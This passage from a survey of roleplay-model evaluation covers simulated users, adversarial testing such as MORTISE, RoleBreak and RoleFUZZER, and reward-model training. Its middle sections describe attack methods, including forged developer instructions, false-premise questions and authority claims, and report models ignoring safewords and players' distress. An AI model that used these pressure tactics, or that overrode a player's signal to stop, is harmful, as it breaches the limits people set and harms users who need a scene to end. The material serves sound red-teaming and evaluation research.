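PingPong offers a little evidence on the other side. Its judges' scores correlated better with people's scores for entertainment (0.65 in English) than for staying in character (0.46), and the Russian results show the same pattern. However, the lower correlation needn't mean that people disagree about what is out of character. If nearly all the replies stayed in character, the scores would have varied little, which could lower the correlation.

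Counting errors can still help a developer reject a model that confuses characters or repeats itself for fifty turns. If two models rarely make such mistakes, the evidence from these five users favours choosing between them by asking what each person likes.

### Why MiniMax's model came 14th

M2-her came first on Role-Play Bench but 14th of 16 on PALATE, ahead of only Grok 4.3 and CoSER-Llama-3.1-70B. It was 5.7 points behind 13th place on PALATE, so a little noise doesn't explain its low rank. Zhu and colleagues don't identify a cause, saying only that specialised training doesn't automatically give a model an advantage across characters and users. Their detailed scores suggest some possible causes.

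On the general rubric, M2-her had the fifth-highest score for respecting the user's control over their own actions (4.68), which MiniMax had claimed as a strength. M2-her scored near the bottom for varied language (2.46), moving the story forward (2.56) and giving the user an inviting opening (2.62). These low scores fit a plain, brief style. PALATE's instructions call for two to four paragraphs with concrete sensory detail and nuanced narration, which would put M2-her at a disadvantage because MiniMax had trained it to keep replies short.

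Style can't account for everything, though, because M2-her had the second-lowest score for keeping a stable personality over a whole conversation and the third-lowest for memory and for consistent facts. These are close to the qualities on which MiniMax ranked it first. Perhaps a judge who finds a conversation dull marks it down on every quality, or M2-her handles unfamiliar instructions badly. The two tests also used different characters, simulated users and competing models. Rerunning PALATE with a prompt for short, plain replies would show how much of the gap comes from the instructions.

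### What a realism test should cover

The 56% result is for single messages, each in a conversation that a real person had steered up to that point. A simulator could imitate someone's phrasing well and still be a bad substitute for them over forty turns. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from those behind CharacterBench and PersonaEval) examines which faults existing realism tests miss. The users in that study worked with AI agents on things like websites and images, but the same faults could occur in roleplay.

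One study planted ten faults in simulated users. Some users pursued the wrong goal or stopped too early, while others favoured one agent or approved broken work. Three existing sets of tests caught six, five and six of the ten faults, and their combined scores even favoured users who approved broken work. In one replay with no planted fault, a simulated user called two agents' results "perfect" although only one agent had made the requested logo and banner. A test that relied on this user's reactions would rate the two agents equally.

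Zhou and colleagues propose checking simulators at three levels, starting with whether simulated users rank systems in the same order as real users do. They applied this check to six simulators, using nine agents that form 36 pairs. The simulator whose users behaved most like real users as a group ordered about 26 pairs correctly. Another, with less realistic group behaviour, ordered about 30 correctly. The difference is small, but it suggests that lifelike behaviour doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. PALATE has no such check yet, because the five people didn't rate conversations with all 16 models.

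The second level compares the behaviour of simulated and real users as groups, such as how often they correct the system or how they react to its errors. One planted fault, making the simulated users stop too early, improved some of the scores. The ordinary simulated users wrote more messages than real people, so stopping early brought their conversations closer to the real average length. In roleplay, when a player gives up is important evidence about the character. PALATE's simulators can leave, but the 56% figure covers only the messages they write, not when they leave.

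Group behaviour also includes how much users reveal. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an "easy mode" in which simulated users volunteer details before anyone asks. Real people tend to hold them back, so a companion that earns a lonely user's trust should learn more than one that asks question after question. Liu and colleagues therefore make disclosure depend on the companion's behaviour. Their simulated user moves through five ordered stages of openness and returns to an earlier one when the companion damages the relationship.

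The third level is whether each simulated user keeps the goals, limits and manner of the person it represents. Manner is the easiest to fake. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model given a long personal profile acts on a trait that the task never mentions. For example, a model playing a vegan has to order dinner in four versions of the same scenario: a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop app. The best model passed 84.7% of all tasks, but models passed all four versions of a scenario only 37.9% to 64.3% of the time. Some drop is expected, since a model with an independent 84.7% chance of passing each version would pass all four about 51% of the time. Inconsistency still matters, because a simulated player who asks for no spiders and then happily explores Pell's spider-filled cellar would hide a breach of that limit.

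Researchers could plant faults in the character as well. Pell might mention a steam train, forget that the player has paid ten crowns, or decide what the player does next. If real players object to half of these faults but simulated players thank him and carry on, the simulator is too cooperative to reveal such faults.

A simulator may also have learned habits specific to the original conversation. In one of the faults that Zhou and colleagues planted, a user's irritation with one agent became a permanent trait, so the simulated user criticized even good work. PALATE could have the same problem, because all five people talked only to DeepSeek V4 Flash. If that model often spoke for them, their simulators may have learned to complain about being spoken for, even when talking to models that don't do it.

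The new tests by Zhou and colleagues caught all ten faults, but the researchers had designed them knowing where earlier tests fell short. The tests are also much better at spotting a faulty group of conversations than a single faulty one. When the researchers set the threshold to let through only 5% of conversations with planted faults affecting individual users, they kept only 10% of the sound ones. A developer could use such tests to choose a simulator but couldn't rely on them to filter out individual bad conversations.

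### The limit of five users

PALATE's 1,600 conversations make its scores for these five people more precise, but they add no new people. If a tenth of all roleplay users shared a taste, a random group of five would include no one with that taste 59% of the time (0.9^5). The five were volunteers rather than a random sample, so they could be less varied than that calculation assumes. Their results show that tastes can differ enough to change a model's rank from 1st to 13th, but not how often this happens among the millions who use roleplay apps.

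Some of the ten test characters may have appeared in the conversations that trained the simulators, so the test doesn't establish how well a simulator handles a character that is new to the person it simulates. PALATE's system prompt also prohibits explicit sexual content and graphic violence, which excludes some of the scenes where users are most likely to test a platform limit.

Zhu and colleagues plan to recruit more people and compare PALATE's rankings with human ones. Even a small comparison would help. If each of the five people talked to four of the 16 models and rated the conversations, the researchers could check the simulated rankings on six pairs of models per person.

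## Simulated users who provoke or pressure the character

PALATE's simulators imitate five volunteers who wanted a good story. Other users test the character, and some try to make it breach a limit. To simulate them, a researcher has to decide what they are after, because one message can call for different replies depending on the user's aim. The table sorts these users into five types, with invented examples:

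| User | Aim | What the user might do | A good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | To find out what the character knows | Asks Pell what he thinks of steam trains | Pell has no idea what the player means |
| Mistaken | To continue the story, but from a false belief about it | Thanks Pell for forgiving the debt last week | Pell coldly corrects them |
| Mischievous | To take the story somewhere new | Reminds Pell of the night the two of them robbed the customs house | Pell plays along as far as the card allows |
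| Distressed | To make the scene ease off or stop | Says that the scene is getting to them | The model eases or pauses the scene |
| Hostile | To make the model breach a limit | Claims to be the developer and tells Pell to drop his rules | The model keeps to its limits, in Pell's voice if it can |

A live model receives the message without the label. A player who mentions the robbery may be inventing a past for Pell and want him to lower his voice and ask who else knows, or may have mixed him up with another character and need a correction. A test writer who uses this message has to assume one case or the other.

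### Why the strongest attacker makes a poor test user

How often a model breaches its limits in use depends on what its users do and on how it responds to each kind of behaviour. If each conversation contains one main behaviour, then:

> breach rate = sum over all behaviours of (share of users who behave that way × chance that it causes a breach)

Suppose long, forged developer instructions make Pell break character 90% of the time, but only one player in 10,000 sends them. A question about steam trains makes him break character 10% of the time, and one player in 20 asks it. In 10,000 conversations, the forged instructions would cause about one breach and the train question about 50. A simulator rewarded only for breaches would learn to forge instructions, since the reward ignores how common a behaviour is among players.

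Such a simulator can also make far more attempts than a person would. If each rewording of a message has a 1% chance of causing a breach, 500 rewordings give a 99% chance of at least one. Some recorded breaches may be judging errors, because a simulator trained against an LLM judge can elicit replies that the judge wrongly marks as breaches.

This kind of search is still useful for testing platform limits, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors. Hostile users also look for ways past these limits and can share what they find. Even one breach is serious, so a developer needs to know the worst case. A developer who wants to know whether Pell will stay patient with ordinary players needs a different simulator. Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) set out to build one in *RoleFUZZER*. They argue that optimising each message against the model produces inputs that real users rarely send,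 so their system directs the search towards untested situations and keeps each conversation plausible.

### Provoking questions from 2023 and 2024

Early researchers simulated mainly curious and mistaken users. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a separate copy of a small model, LLaMA 7B, for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. GPT-3.5 wrote the training scenes from each character's biography. In a few "protective scenes", an inquisitive partner keeps asking about things the character can't know, and the character responds with confusion. For example, a question about the programming language Python should confuse an ancient Roman.

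Shao and colleagues observed that characters trained on a few such scenes also claimed not to know the answer when asked new provoking questions. In the test interviews, ChatGPT asked harsh questions based on the character's profile and followed up whenever the character dodged one.

*Enhancing Role-playing Systems through Aggressive Queries* (Tang, Ou and colleagues, 2024) describes MORTISE, a system that tests characters less obviously than a direct question about Python would, by hiding a false premise in friendly conversation. One module plans the dialogue, another chooses the topic, a third falsifies a fact about the character, and a fourth works the falsehood into a question. For instance, after some small talk, the simulated user might send greetings to Harry Potter's parents, who died when he was very young. The character fails if he promises to pass the greetings on.

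MORTISE produced questions for 190 characters. People checked a sample of 50 and found that 80% contained false information and 74% concealed it. About a fifth of the questions meant to mislead the model may therefore have contained no false information, and agreeing with those could be correct. The nine models in the main comparison scored between 2.17 and 2.33 out of 5 for consistency with the character.

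Tang and colleagues found that models could answer accurately when told beforehand which fact the question had altered. This suggests that the models often accepted the user's version even though they had learned the correct fact. The researchers used the answers given with this hint as training data, called RoleAD. Human raters gave one model, Baichuan2-Chat-13B, 2.03 before training, 2.33 after training on ordinary roleplay data, and 3.13 after training on RoleAD. The ten test characters did not appear in the RoleAD training set, but MORTISE generated the questions for both, so the gain could partly reflect familiarity with its style of misleading question.

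On CharacterEval, which uses ordinary dialogue, the same model's average consistency score rose slightly, from 2.56 to 2.61, while its empathy score fell from 2.97 to 2.78. Tang and colleagues warn that adversarial training could make a model less adaptable to other kinds of user. For example, if Pell had learned to look for false premises, the character might flatly deny the customs house robbery and end the mischievous player's story.

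*RoleBreak* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a second study with the same lead author, focuses on this problem. It identifies two conditions under which characters fail. In the first, the user raises a subject that the role description or the model's roleplay training doesn't cover. In the second, the user's request conflicts with the role, which may happen through an oversight or because the user wants a new storyline.

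A Beethoven character provides examples of both. A version trained to refuse modern topics says he doesn't know Python but explains plate tectonics, because his training included no refusals about geology. He also writes a sorting program when the request is in Chinese. When a user asks about his recent symphony with Mozart, he apologises and says they never worked together. MORTISE would treat the symphony as a false premise that the character should catch, but Tang and colleagues count the denial as a failure because they assume the user is writing fan fiction.

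They then tested models with 1,013 questions for 50 anonymised characters. Some questions came from unrelated fields, some were in Chinese, and others asked about gaps in the character's biography. To create conflicts, the researchers replaced a role description with that of a similar character. GPT-4 judged how often a reply was out of character and how well the story held together:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Replies out of character | Story coherence, out of 5 |
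|---|---|---|
| Original | 59% | 3.45 |
| Protective training, as in Character-LLM | 54% | 3.19 |
| DITTO, trained on refusals | 44% | 3.22 |
| RoleFact, which checks what the character should know | 40% | 3.14 |
| Narrator Mode | 41% | 3.78 |

The three methods that rely on refusals reduced errors but made the stories less coherent. Narrator Mode, the paper's own method, first expands the role description and sketches the scene, then checks the character's reply against both. It made about as few errors as the best refusal method and kept the story moving.

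One of the published examples raises doubts about the scoring. A user addresses the Hongwu Emperor, who ruled China until 1398, as the head of the Organisation of African Unity and asks about its goals in 1963. The emperor answers that the organisation was founded long after his reign, then imagines what its leader would want. Tang and colleagues present this as a success for Narrator Mode, but a fourteenth-century ruler could not know when the organisation was founded. The reply would get the lowest mark on CharacterBench's scale for knowledge boundaries.

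### How RoleFUZZER chooses and controls its users

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many generated inputs and recording which ones make it fail. A coverage-guided fuzzer also tracks which parts of the program or input space it has tried, and concentrates on the rest. In RoleFUZZER, the program is a model playing a role, each input is a simulated user with a background and a goal, and a failure is a reply that breaches the role's specification.

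A role specification describes the role and lists its principles. Each principle has criteria for full adherence, partial deviation and clear breach. Ghate and colleagues wrote specifications with four principles each for five roles: a tutor, a financial adviser, a job interviewer, a villain in a fantasy game, and an agent that edits customer records on the web.

To map user behaviour, they adapted a taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, who had studied 1,200 conversations between people and AI systems. One axis of the map describes what the user wants done:

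- find information
- process information
- get guidance on how to do something
- create content

The other axis describes how the user goes about it:

- being sociable
- building a shared understanding
- managing the system
- managing the conversation

These 4 × 4 behaviours, crossed with the four principles, make 64 cells. In one cell, a friendly player might ask the villain about the history of his castle in a way that tempts him to become helpful. A cell counts as covered once a conversation aimed at its principle contains one approved message of that kind, whether or not the villain fails.

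GPT-5-mini runs every part of the system except the model under test, but each part gets different information:

| Part | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The grid, the principles and results from earlier conversations | Writes the user's background, manner and goal |
| User simulator | Its scenario, the conversation and notes from the monitor | Writes the user's messages |
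| Monitor | The scenario, the conversation and the target cell | Rejects implausible messages and nudges the user towards the target cell |
| Model under test | Its role and the conversation | Replies in the role |
| Judge | The conversation so far, the principles and the breach criteria | Scores each reply on all four principles |

The simulator and the monitor never see the judge's scores, so the simulated user must read the replies, as a real user would, to tell which phrases nearly worked and press harder on them. If the monitor rejects a message three times, the conversation ends and doesn't count towards the main results. The monitor had the simulator revise 16% of messages, which suggests that an unsupervised simulator would have strayed regularly.

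The planner sees the scores only between conversations. A test of one model in one role, which Ghate and colleagues call a campaign, has eight rounds of 30 conversations of eight turns each. In the first round, 15% of the conversations start from a fixed set of example situations, 40% explore cells with little coverage, and 45% vary a scenario that has already produced a severe score in its cell. By the last round, these variations make up 60%. The planner may change how forcefully the user pushes, or move the same kind of pressure to a different situation.

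The planner returns to scenarios that have caused trouble, so the published breach rates depend on which scenarios it repeats and don't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter a breach. The planner also adapts separately to each model, so two models playing the same villain face different simulated users.

### Coverage and human checks

Ghate and colleagues ran 15 campaigns, testing three models in five roles. Each campaign covered at least 89% of the grid (57 of 64 cells), and 12 covered more than 98%. For comparison, they asked the planner to invent difficult users from the role specification alone. With the same number of conversations, these users covered between 39% and 69% of the grid, depending on the role. Without the grid, the planner evidently repeats the same few kinds of difficult behavior.

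The comparison favors RoleFUZZER a little, because only its planner was trying to fill the grid. Ghate and colleagues therefore also measured variety with text embeddings, which place messages of similar meaning close together. By this measure, the grid made users 19% more diverse and led to 26% more types of failure. These gains are smaller than the difference in coverage, but they don't depend on the grid's categories.

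A second comparison kept the grid but picked target cells at random. This version also reached most of the grid, but more slowly. In campaigns where it passed 90% coverage, it needed 193 conversations on average, while RoleFUZZER needed 116. Most of the coverage benefit therefore comes from having a grid, and the planner's choice of cells mainly reduces the number of conversations needed.

Four graduate students annotated a sample of 80 conversations. They rated 87.1% of the simulated messages as acceptably natural, 95.3% as faithful to the assigned user, and 95.9% as responsive to the previous reply. They didn't judge how common such users are, and Ghate and colleagues don't claim that the simulated users represent any real population.

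The annotators also scored the models' replies with the judge's criteria. On the three-level scale, the judge agreed with an annotator 76.1% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 77.0% of the time. The figures for whether a reply was a clear breach were 90.7% and 91.0%. The judge's agreement on clear breaches was lowest for the villain, at 86.1%, among the five roles.

When most replies are fine, raters often agree by chance. Two raters who each marked a random 10% of replies as breaches would agree on 82% of all replies. Comparing the judge with a second human is therefore more informative than the 90.7% agreement alone. In 13 cases, the judge reported a clear breach that both annotators had rejected. Ten of these errors followed a real breach of the same principle earlier in the conversation, and they didn't change the totals because RoleFUZZER counts each conversation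 by its worst reply.

### Lord Malachar and the safeword

The villain is Lord Malachar the Undying, an undead king who despises mortals. His specification requires him to stay menacing and in character, respect the player's safety signals, and convey violence without graphic detail. Safety signals include the safeword "lantern", a request to stop, the player saying they are under 18, and signs of real distress.

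The table gives the percentage of conversations that contained at least one clear breach of each principle. The last row is a plain average of the four:

| Principle | Qwen3-32B | Gemma4-31B-it | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain menace | 0.5 | 8.3 | 27.0 |
| Stay in character | 4.0 | 19.7 | 73.0 |
| Respect safety signals | 58.0 | 62.4 | 3.8 |
| Keep violence within the genre | 19.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
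| Average | 20.4 | 25.6 | 26.1 |

Qwen and Gemma overrode safety signals in well over half of their conversations. Claude hardly ever did, but it broke character in nearly three quarters of its conversations. When the planner varied scenarios in which Claude had broken character, Claude broke character again in 86% of 42 variations.

Ghate and colleagues suggest that each model falls back on a default from its training, which for Claude is to put safety first. They cite Moral RolePlay, whose results are consistent with this but don't establish the cause. The wording of the role could also matter, because two of Malachar's principles conflict.

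Under the character principle, Malachar may never acknowledge that the scene is a game. The safety principle requires him to reduce the intensity, pause or stop at once when the player gives a signal. One reply can satisfy both principles. If the player writes "lantern", Malachar could lower his staff and say that the hall will be silent until the traveller speaks again. This would pause the scene without him showing warmth or mentioning the game. The criteria allow a light touch of character in such a reply, and they mark down a policy lecture where a short pause in the villain's voice would be enough.

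Real distress is a harder case. Suppose a player says that the dungeon scene reminds her of something that happened to her and that she is shaking. A considerate reply would ask whether she is all right and what she would like to do. But the menace criteria list concern for the player's wellbeing as a clear breach, and the character principle treats acknowledging that the scene is fiction the same way. Malachar's silent hall would still score perfectly on all four principles. The player would have no sign that she had been understood, and might wonder whether the silence was part of the story.

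The conflict is sharper when a player sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI, because an honest answer would count as a failure to stay in character, as in RMTBench.

The specification doesn't rank its principles for cases where they conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its instructions, and so does RoleFUZZER's own web agent role, which puts the organisation's policies above the user's preferences. Malachar's prompt instead contains the instruction to stay in character three times, in slightly different words. Qwen and Gemma may have ignored safety signals partly because the prompt emphasised the role so heavily. A follow-up could easily test this by adding one sentence that gives safety signals priority and rerunning the same scenarios.

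Some of Claude's breaches may also have been reasonable replies. The breaches were concentrated in conversations where the player had stepped outside the story or tried to control the scene as a game. A player who has left the fiction may want an answer from outside it. The published rates don't separate such replies from those in which Claude abandoned an ordinary villain's speech for no good reason.

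### Opposite errors in a single breach rate

Gemma and Claude are nearly identical on the plain average, at 25.6% and 26.1%. Qwen looks best at 20.4%, although it overrode safety signals in 58% of its conversations. Another summary counts only breaches of the principle each conversation was designed to test. By the seventh turn, Qwen and Gemma had each clearly breached that principle in 30% of their conversations, and Claude in 38%. A reader who saw only these numbers would think the three models had much the same problem.

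Developers would need opposite remedies. Training Claude to stay in the role more firmly might help it, while the same training could make Qwen and Gemma even less likely to stop. To choose a remedy, a developer needs one rate for conversations with a genuine safety signal and another for conversations without one:

> total error rate = s × (missed signals) + (1 − s) × (needless exits)

Here s is the share of conversations that contain a genuine signal. Suppose model A misses 60% of signals and leaves the role needlessly in 10% of conversations without one, while model B misses 4% of signals and leaves the role needlessly in 66% of conversations without one. If half of the test conversations contain a signal, both models have a total error rate of 35%.

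In a real app, signals might appear in only 2% of conversations. Model A's error rate would then be 11% and model B's about 65%. But per 10,000 conversations, A would continue the scene for 120 players who needed it to stop, compared with eight for B. B would also interrupt 5,488 more scenes than A for no reason. On these numbers, a developer should prefer B only if ignoring a player in trouble is at least 49 times as bad as spoiling a scene. A single breach rate counts the two errors as equally bad, though people could reasonably disagree about how to weigh them.

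RoleFUZZER's published results can't be put into this formula because they don't include the number of conversations in which the player gave a signal. Qwen overrode a signal in 58% of all its conversations, so its rate among conversations that contained one could be anywhere from 58% to 100%. Claude's low figure is also hard to interpret, because a player has less reason to use a safeword if the model has already stopped playing the villain.

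Qwen clearly breached the safety principle far more often than it clearly breached whichever principle was being tested, so at least a fifth of its conversations must contain a safety breach that the planner wasn't aiming for. Perhaps players often used the safeword in scenes designed to test something else, since every scenario mentioned it. Or the judge may have mistaken a frightened character's pleas for signs of real distress, the same confusion that makes Pell's doorstep scene difficult. Annotators could settle this by marking whether the player or the player's character is speaking in each message that the judge treated as a signal.

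### Service roles with explicit prohibitions

Pressure tests are easier to score when a role has concrete prohibitions. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026) tests three service roles. A healthcare assistant must not diagnose or prescribe, a customer support agent must not promise unauthorised refunds, and a financial adviser must not guarantee returns. People can usually tell from the words whether an adviser has guaranteed a return, but they can disagree at length about whether Malachar has become too sympathetic.

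The simulated user in this study is openly adversarial. Its six strategies include drawing the model out of its role, asking confusing questions, claiming authority and appealing to emotion. Each conversation has ten turns. The healthcare assistant's overall robustness score fell from 0.837 out of 1 when the user used only the first strategy to 0.634 when it used several. The customer support agent's score fell from 0.867 to 0.693, and the financial adviser's fell from 0.850 to 0.661.

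Shouqi and colleagues conclude that tests with one strategy overestimate a model's robustness. But the single strategy was one of the easier ones, so the drop could come from harder strategies as much as from variety. Running each strategy alone would distinguish the two explanations.

The scoring also loses some of the benefit of clear prohibitions because it relies on rules and keyword patterns. The patterns for a forbidden diagnosis include the words "you have". If the program matches them literally, "Do you have a fever?" counts as a violation, while "this looks like shingles to me" passes. Another part of the score rewards words typical of the role. In the study's worked example, an assistant that uses five such words where the program expects 20 loses 0.225 points out of 1 for role fidelity, although a patient might prefer the plainer language. Still, on a sample of 60 turns, the scores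 correlated with those of three experts at 0.75 to 0.82.

RoleFUZZER's web agent allowed a firmer check. The system saved every customer record the agent changed, and a program searched the saved data for breaches, such as a record deleted without the required step. Ghate and colleagues measured the LLM judge's agreement with this program using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.88 for obtaining the user's consent, 0.86 for following the order of policies and 0.89 for protecting secret information. It was only 0.14 for carrying out instructions exactly, mostly because the saved records couldn't show which steps the agent had skipped. For Malachar, the conversation is the only record to inspect.

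The two studies also differ on when failures occur. Shouqi and colleagues rarely saw a breach of the prohibitions in the first three turns and saw many more after turn six, so they warn that short tests underestimate failures. In RoleFUZZER's villain campaigns, at least half of the clear breaches counted by turn seven had happened by turn two. The difference probably comes from the simulated users. The stress test favours easier strategies in the first three turns and makes the rest available afterwards, so a late failure may be due to a harder strategy as much as to the length of the conversation. A researcher could separate these effects by using the same strategies in a random order.

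The main runs of the stress test used Llama 3.3 70B as both the model under test and the simulated user, with three repetitions. In a smaller comparison, the healthcare assistant scored 0.634 with Llama, 0.681 with GPT-4o mini and 0.712 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. These models are old by late 2026, and the differences between adjacent scores are about as large as the variation between repetitions.

### How close the simulated players are to real ones

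RoleFUZZER's planner drew on 128 real conversations per role for the tutor, the adviser and the interviewer, all from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. WildChat contains too few confrontations with villains, so Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 32 scenes that seeded the campaigns for Malachar, the villain, and the researchers spot-checked them. Malachar's simulated players are therefore the most artificial of the conversational users, although the player's feelings matter most in that role.

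The simulator's instructions also make its users unusually stubborn. They must keep pursuing their goal, push back against evasive answers, and raise further needs after a helpful answer. A real player who is bored by Malachar's third refusal might close the app. This persistence suits a test that looks for weaknesses, but it gives the model more chances to fail than many real players would.

In other ways the conversations may be too easy. Eight turns are enough for a player to use a safeword, but a companion app user may spend months persuading a character to abandon its limits. A model that responds well to the first sign of distress may respond badly by the fifth. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their short conversations could miss this kind of decline.

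The tests covered three models, all in English, and none was its developer's most capable. Each ran with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. The difference between Claude and the two open models is large enough that a fair amount of noise wouldn't erase it, but three models are too few to show whether closed and open models differ this way in general. Simulated users also can't show how often a curious player turns hostile or a mischievous one becomes upset. Researchers would need conversations or reports from real players to measure that.

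The grid leaves out part of what makes a player difficult. Shelby and colleagues designed their taxonomy for requests to general-purpose assistants, and it has no axis for emotion or for how pressure builds. A test campaign could cover the whole grid without including a player who starts the scene happy and becomes distressed halfway through.

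## Training experiments with learned rewards

A pressure test can reveal that a model drops its role too easily or ignores a player who wants to stop. Correcting either fault with reinforcement learning requires a score for every practice reply, which is more than any player can supply. Researchers have tried several other sources of scores. Even an accurate reward model such as RoleRM is useful here only if training on its scores makes the model play Pell better. The gains from the reward itself are mostly modest, and most of the measurements relied on language models as judges.

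### ChARM: a margin that varies with the pair

ChARM, by Fang and colleagues, changes how a reward model learns from pairs of replies. They argue that the Bradley–Terry method treats every pair alike, although some replies differ greatly in quality, others hardly at all, and some labels are wrong. ChARM's loss for each pair, which training tries to reduce, is:

> loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected − M)

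M is the margin by which the preferred reply's reward should exceed the rejected reply's. It is calculated from the reward model, which is still a language model and can estimate the probability of each reply. M is the negative logarithm of the rejected reply's probability minus that of the preferred reply's. If the model assigns the preferred reply a higher probability, M is positive and training requires a wider gap between the rewards.

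Suppose the reward model scores the preferred reply 1 point above the other. Training pushes to widen that gap with a strength of 1 − sigmoid(1 − M), which is 0.27 for M = 0, 0.50 for M = 1 and 0.12 for M = −1. The pair with M = 1 affects the reward model about four times as much as the one with M = −1. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also reduces the effect of correct labels that are surprising. For example, if annotators loved the one reply in which Pell laughed at himself, their choice would have little effect on the model.

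Experts labelled 4,873 pairs of replies for the consistency reward model and 4,600 for the attractiveness reward model. Each model then selected more training pairs from an unlabelled pool. For the pairs it was least confident about, other language models rewrote the worse reply to make it clearly worse, for instance by removing gestures and expressions. Starting from 4,800 labelled pairs, average accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds of this process, then fell back to 61.3% after four.

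For characters that weren't in the reward models' training data, ChARM agreed with human labels on 64% of pairs for consistency and 63% for attractiveness. A plain Bradley–Terry model reached 51% and 52%, barely better than guessing.

Fang and colleagues then used both kinds of reward for direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of replies, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. RolePlayEval is their own benchmark, and all scores are out of 5:

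| Model and reward | CharacterEval | RolePlayEval, Chinese | RolePlayEval, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before DPO | 3.25 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ChARM | 3.58 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before DPO | 3.31 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Bradley–Terry | 3.51 | 3.98 | 4.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ChARM | 3.75 | 4.07 | 4.10 |

The weak reward made the smaller model worse on RolePlayEval. ChARM improved the model's average in both languages, but its English empathy score fell from 3.90 to 3.65, even though the attractiveness reward was meant to cover emotional expression.

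Five people also compared the larger ChARM model's replies with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Doubao in 200 contexts, and preferred the ChARM model to all three. They didn't compare it with the same model before DPO or with the Bradley–Terry version, so their preference doesn't show that the new margin helped.

### Scoring four replies alone and together

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) adjusts each reply's score using the average and spread of scores in its group. The judge normally reads each reply alone, but in Comparative Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Ye and colleagues, it reads the whole group before scoring any reply.

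Suppose the player brings Pell half the money, and the model writes four replies. Readers would rank them in the order of the table below. The scores are invented, and the adjusted scores, in brackets, determine whether training makes a reply more or less likely:

| Pell's reply | Scored alone | Scored alone again | Scored together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pockets a coin for his trouble and calls the payment short | 0.8 (+0.58) | 0.7 (0.00) | 0.9 (+1.18) |
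| Counts the coins twice and names the next date | 0.8 (+0.58) | 0.9 (+1.07) | 0.7 (+0.59) |
| Thanks the player and says good night | 0.8 (+0.58) | 0.8 (+0.53) | 0.4 (−0.29) |
| Forgives the whole debt | 0.4 (−1.73) | 0.4 (−1.60) | 0.0 (−1.47) |

All three readings identify the reply that breaks the character card. In the first, the other three replies get equal encouragement, so the model can't learn which of them is best. In the second, small random changes give the dull good-night reply some encouragement and the readers' favourite none. The joint reading ranks all four replies in the right order, with no ties.

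Comparing replies can't correct a fault they all share. If Pell mentions a steam train in every reply, the best one still gets a positive adjusted score. Scoring replies separately has the same weakness, since subtracting the average removes anything common to the group. A judge that favors long replies can also still favor them when it reads the replies together.

To test the idea, Ye and colleagues had people and three LLM judges score five replies in each of 50 conversations. Joint scoring raised the correlation with human scores by 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-72B, which improved the least, supplied the training reward.

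They then trained three models with groups of 16 replies:

| Model | Benchmark | Before | GRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | CharacterEval | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CharacterEval | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | CharacterEval | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CharacterBench | 3.33 | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CharacterBench | 3.57 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | CharacterBench | 3.29 | 3.31 | 3.36 |

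CPO beat GRPO every time, but on CharacterEval it only matched the starting scores of two of the three models. Reinforcement learning with separate scores had slightly lowered those two models' scores.

Ye and colleagues also ran a human comparison, which is missing for ChARM. Three graduate students compared pairs of 15-turn conversations between versions of Qwen2.5-7B and the same simulated user, drawn from 50 scenarios. CPO won more often than the starting model or GRPO, though by a smaller margin than when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge. The students agreed moderately with one another (kappa = 0.473).

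### HER: the model's plan and the character's thoughts

In *HER*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce two kinds of thought before its character speaks. The first is the model's own plan, written in the third person and hidden from the player (for example, that Pell should stay courteous and concede nothing). The second is Pell's private thought, which is part of the story: "Twenty crowns. The father never brought so much." The reward model receives Pell's thoughts, words and actions, but not the plan.

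Novels rarely contain both kinds of thinking, so a language model generated the thinking to fit existing dialogue from CoSER. Qwen3-32B was first trained to imitate these examples, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward based on written principles.

A language model explained why one reply was better in each of about 316,000 pairs. Clustering and expert editing reduced 36,373 distinct explanations to 51 principles, one of which is that a character's emotions should change gradually. The reward model chooses the principles that matter in a scene, compares two replies on each, and picks a winner. During training, it compares every new reply with one from a frozen copy of the roleplay model that had learned only by imitation. The new reply scores 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

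Counting how many principles each reply wins on could go badly wrong in the doorstep scene, where the player says in brackets that the eviction is getting to them. A reply in which Pell carries on might win on character, atmosphere, tension and plot, and lose only on respect for the player. Du and colleagues therefore tell the judge to check "negative principles" first and reject any reply that violates one. This protects the player only if one of those principles forbids ignoring a plea to stop.

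Du and colleagues report widely varying figures for the judge's reliability. In one test, a judge with fixed principles agreed with human experts on 60% of pairs. Principles written for each case raised this to 86%, and comparing replies side by side with written reasoning raised it to 93%. On another test set of 800 pairs, the reward model was 74% accurate. Two experts agreed with each other 84% of the time, which Du and colleagues call an approximate ceiling. The 93% exceeds that ceiling, so it probably reflects easier pairs or some other advantage.

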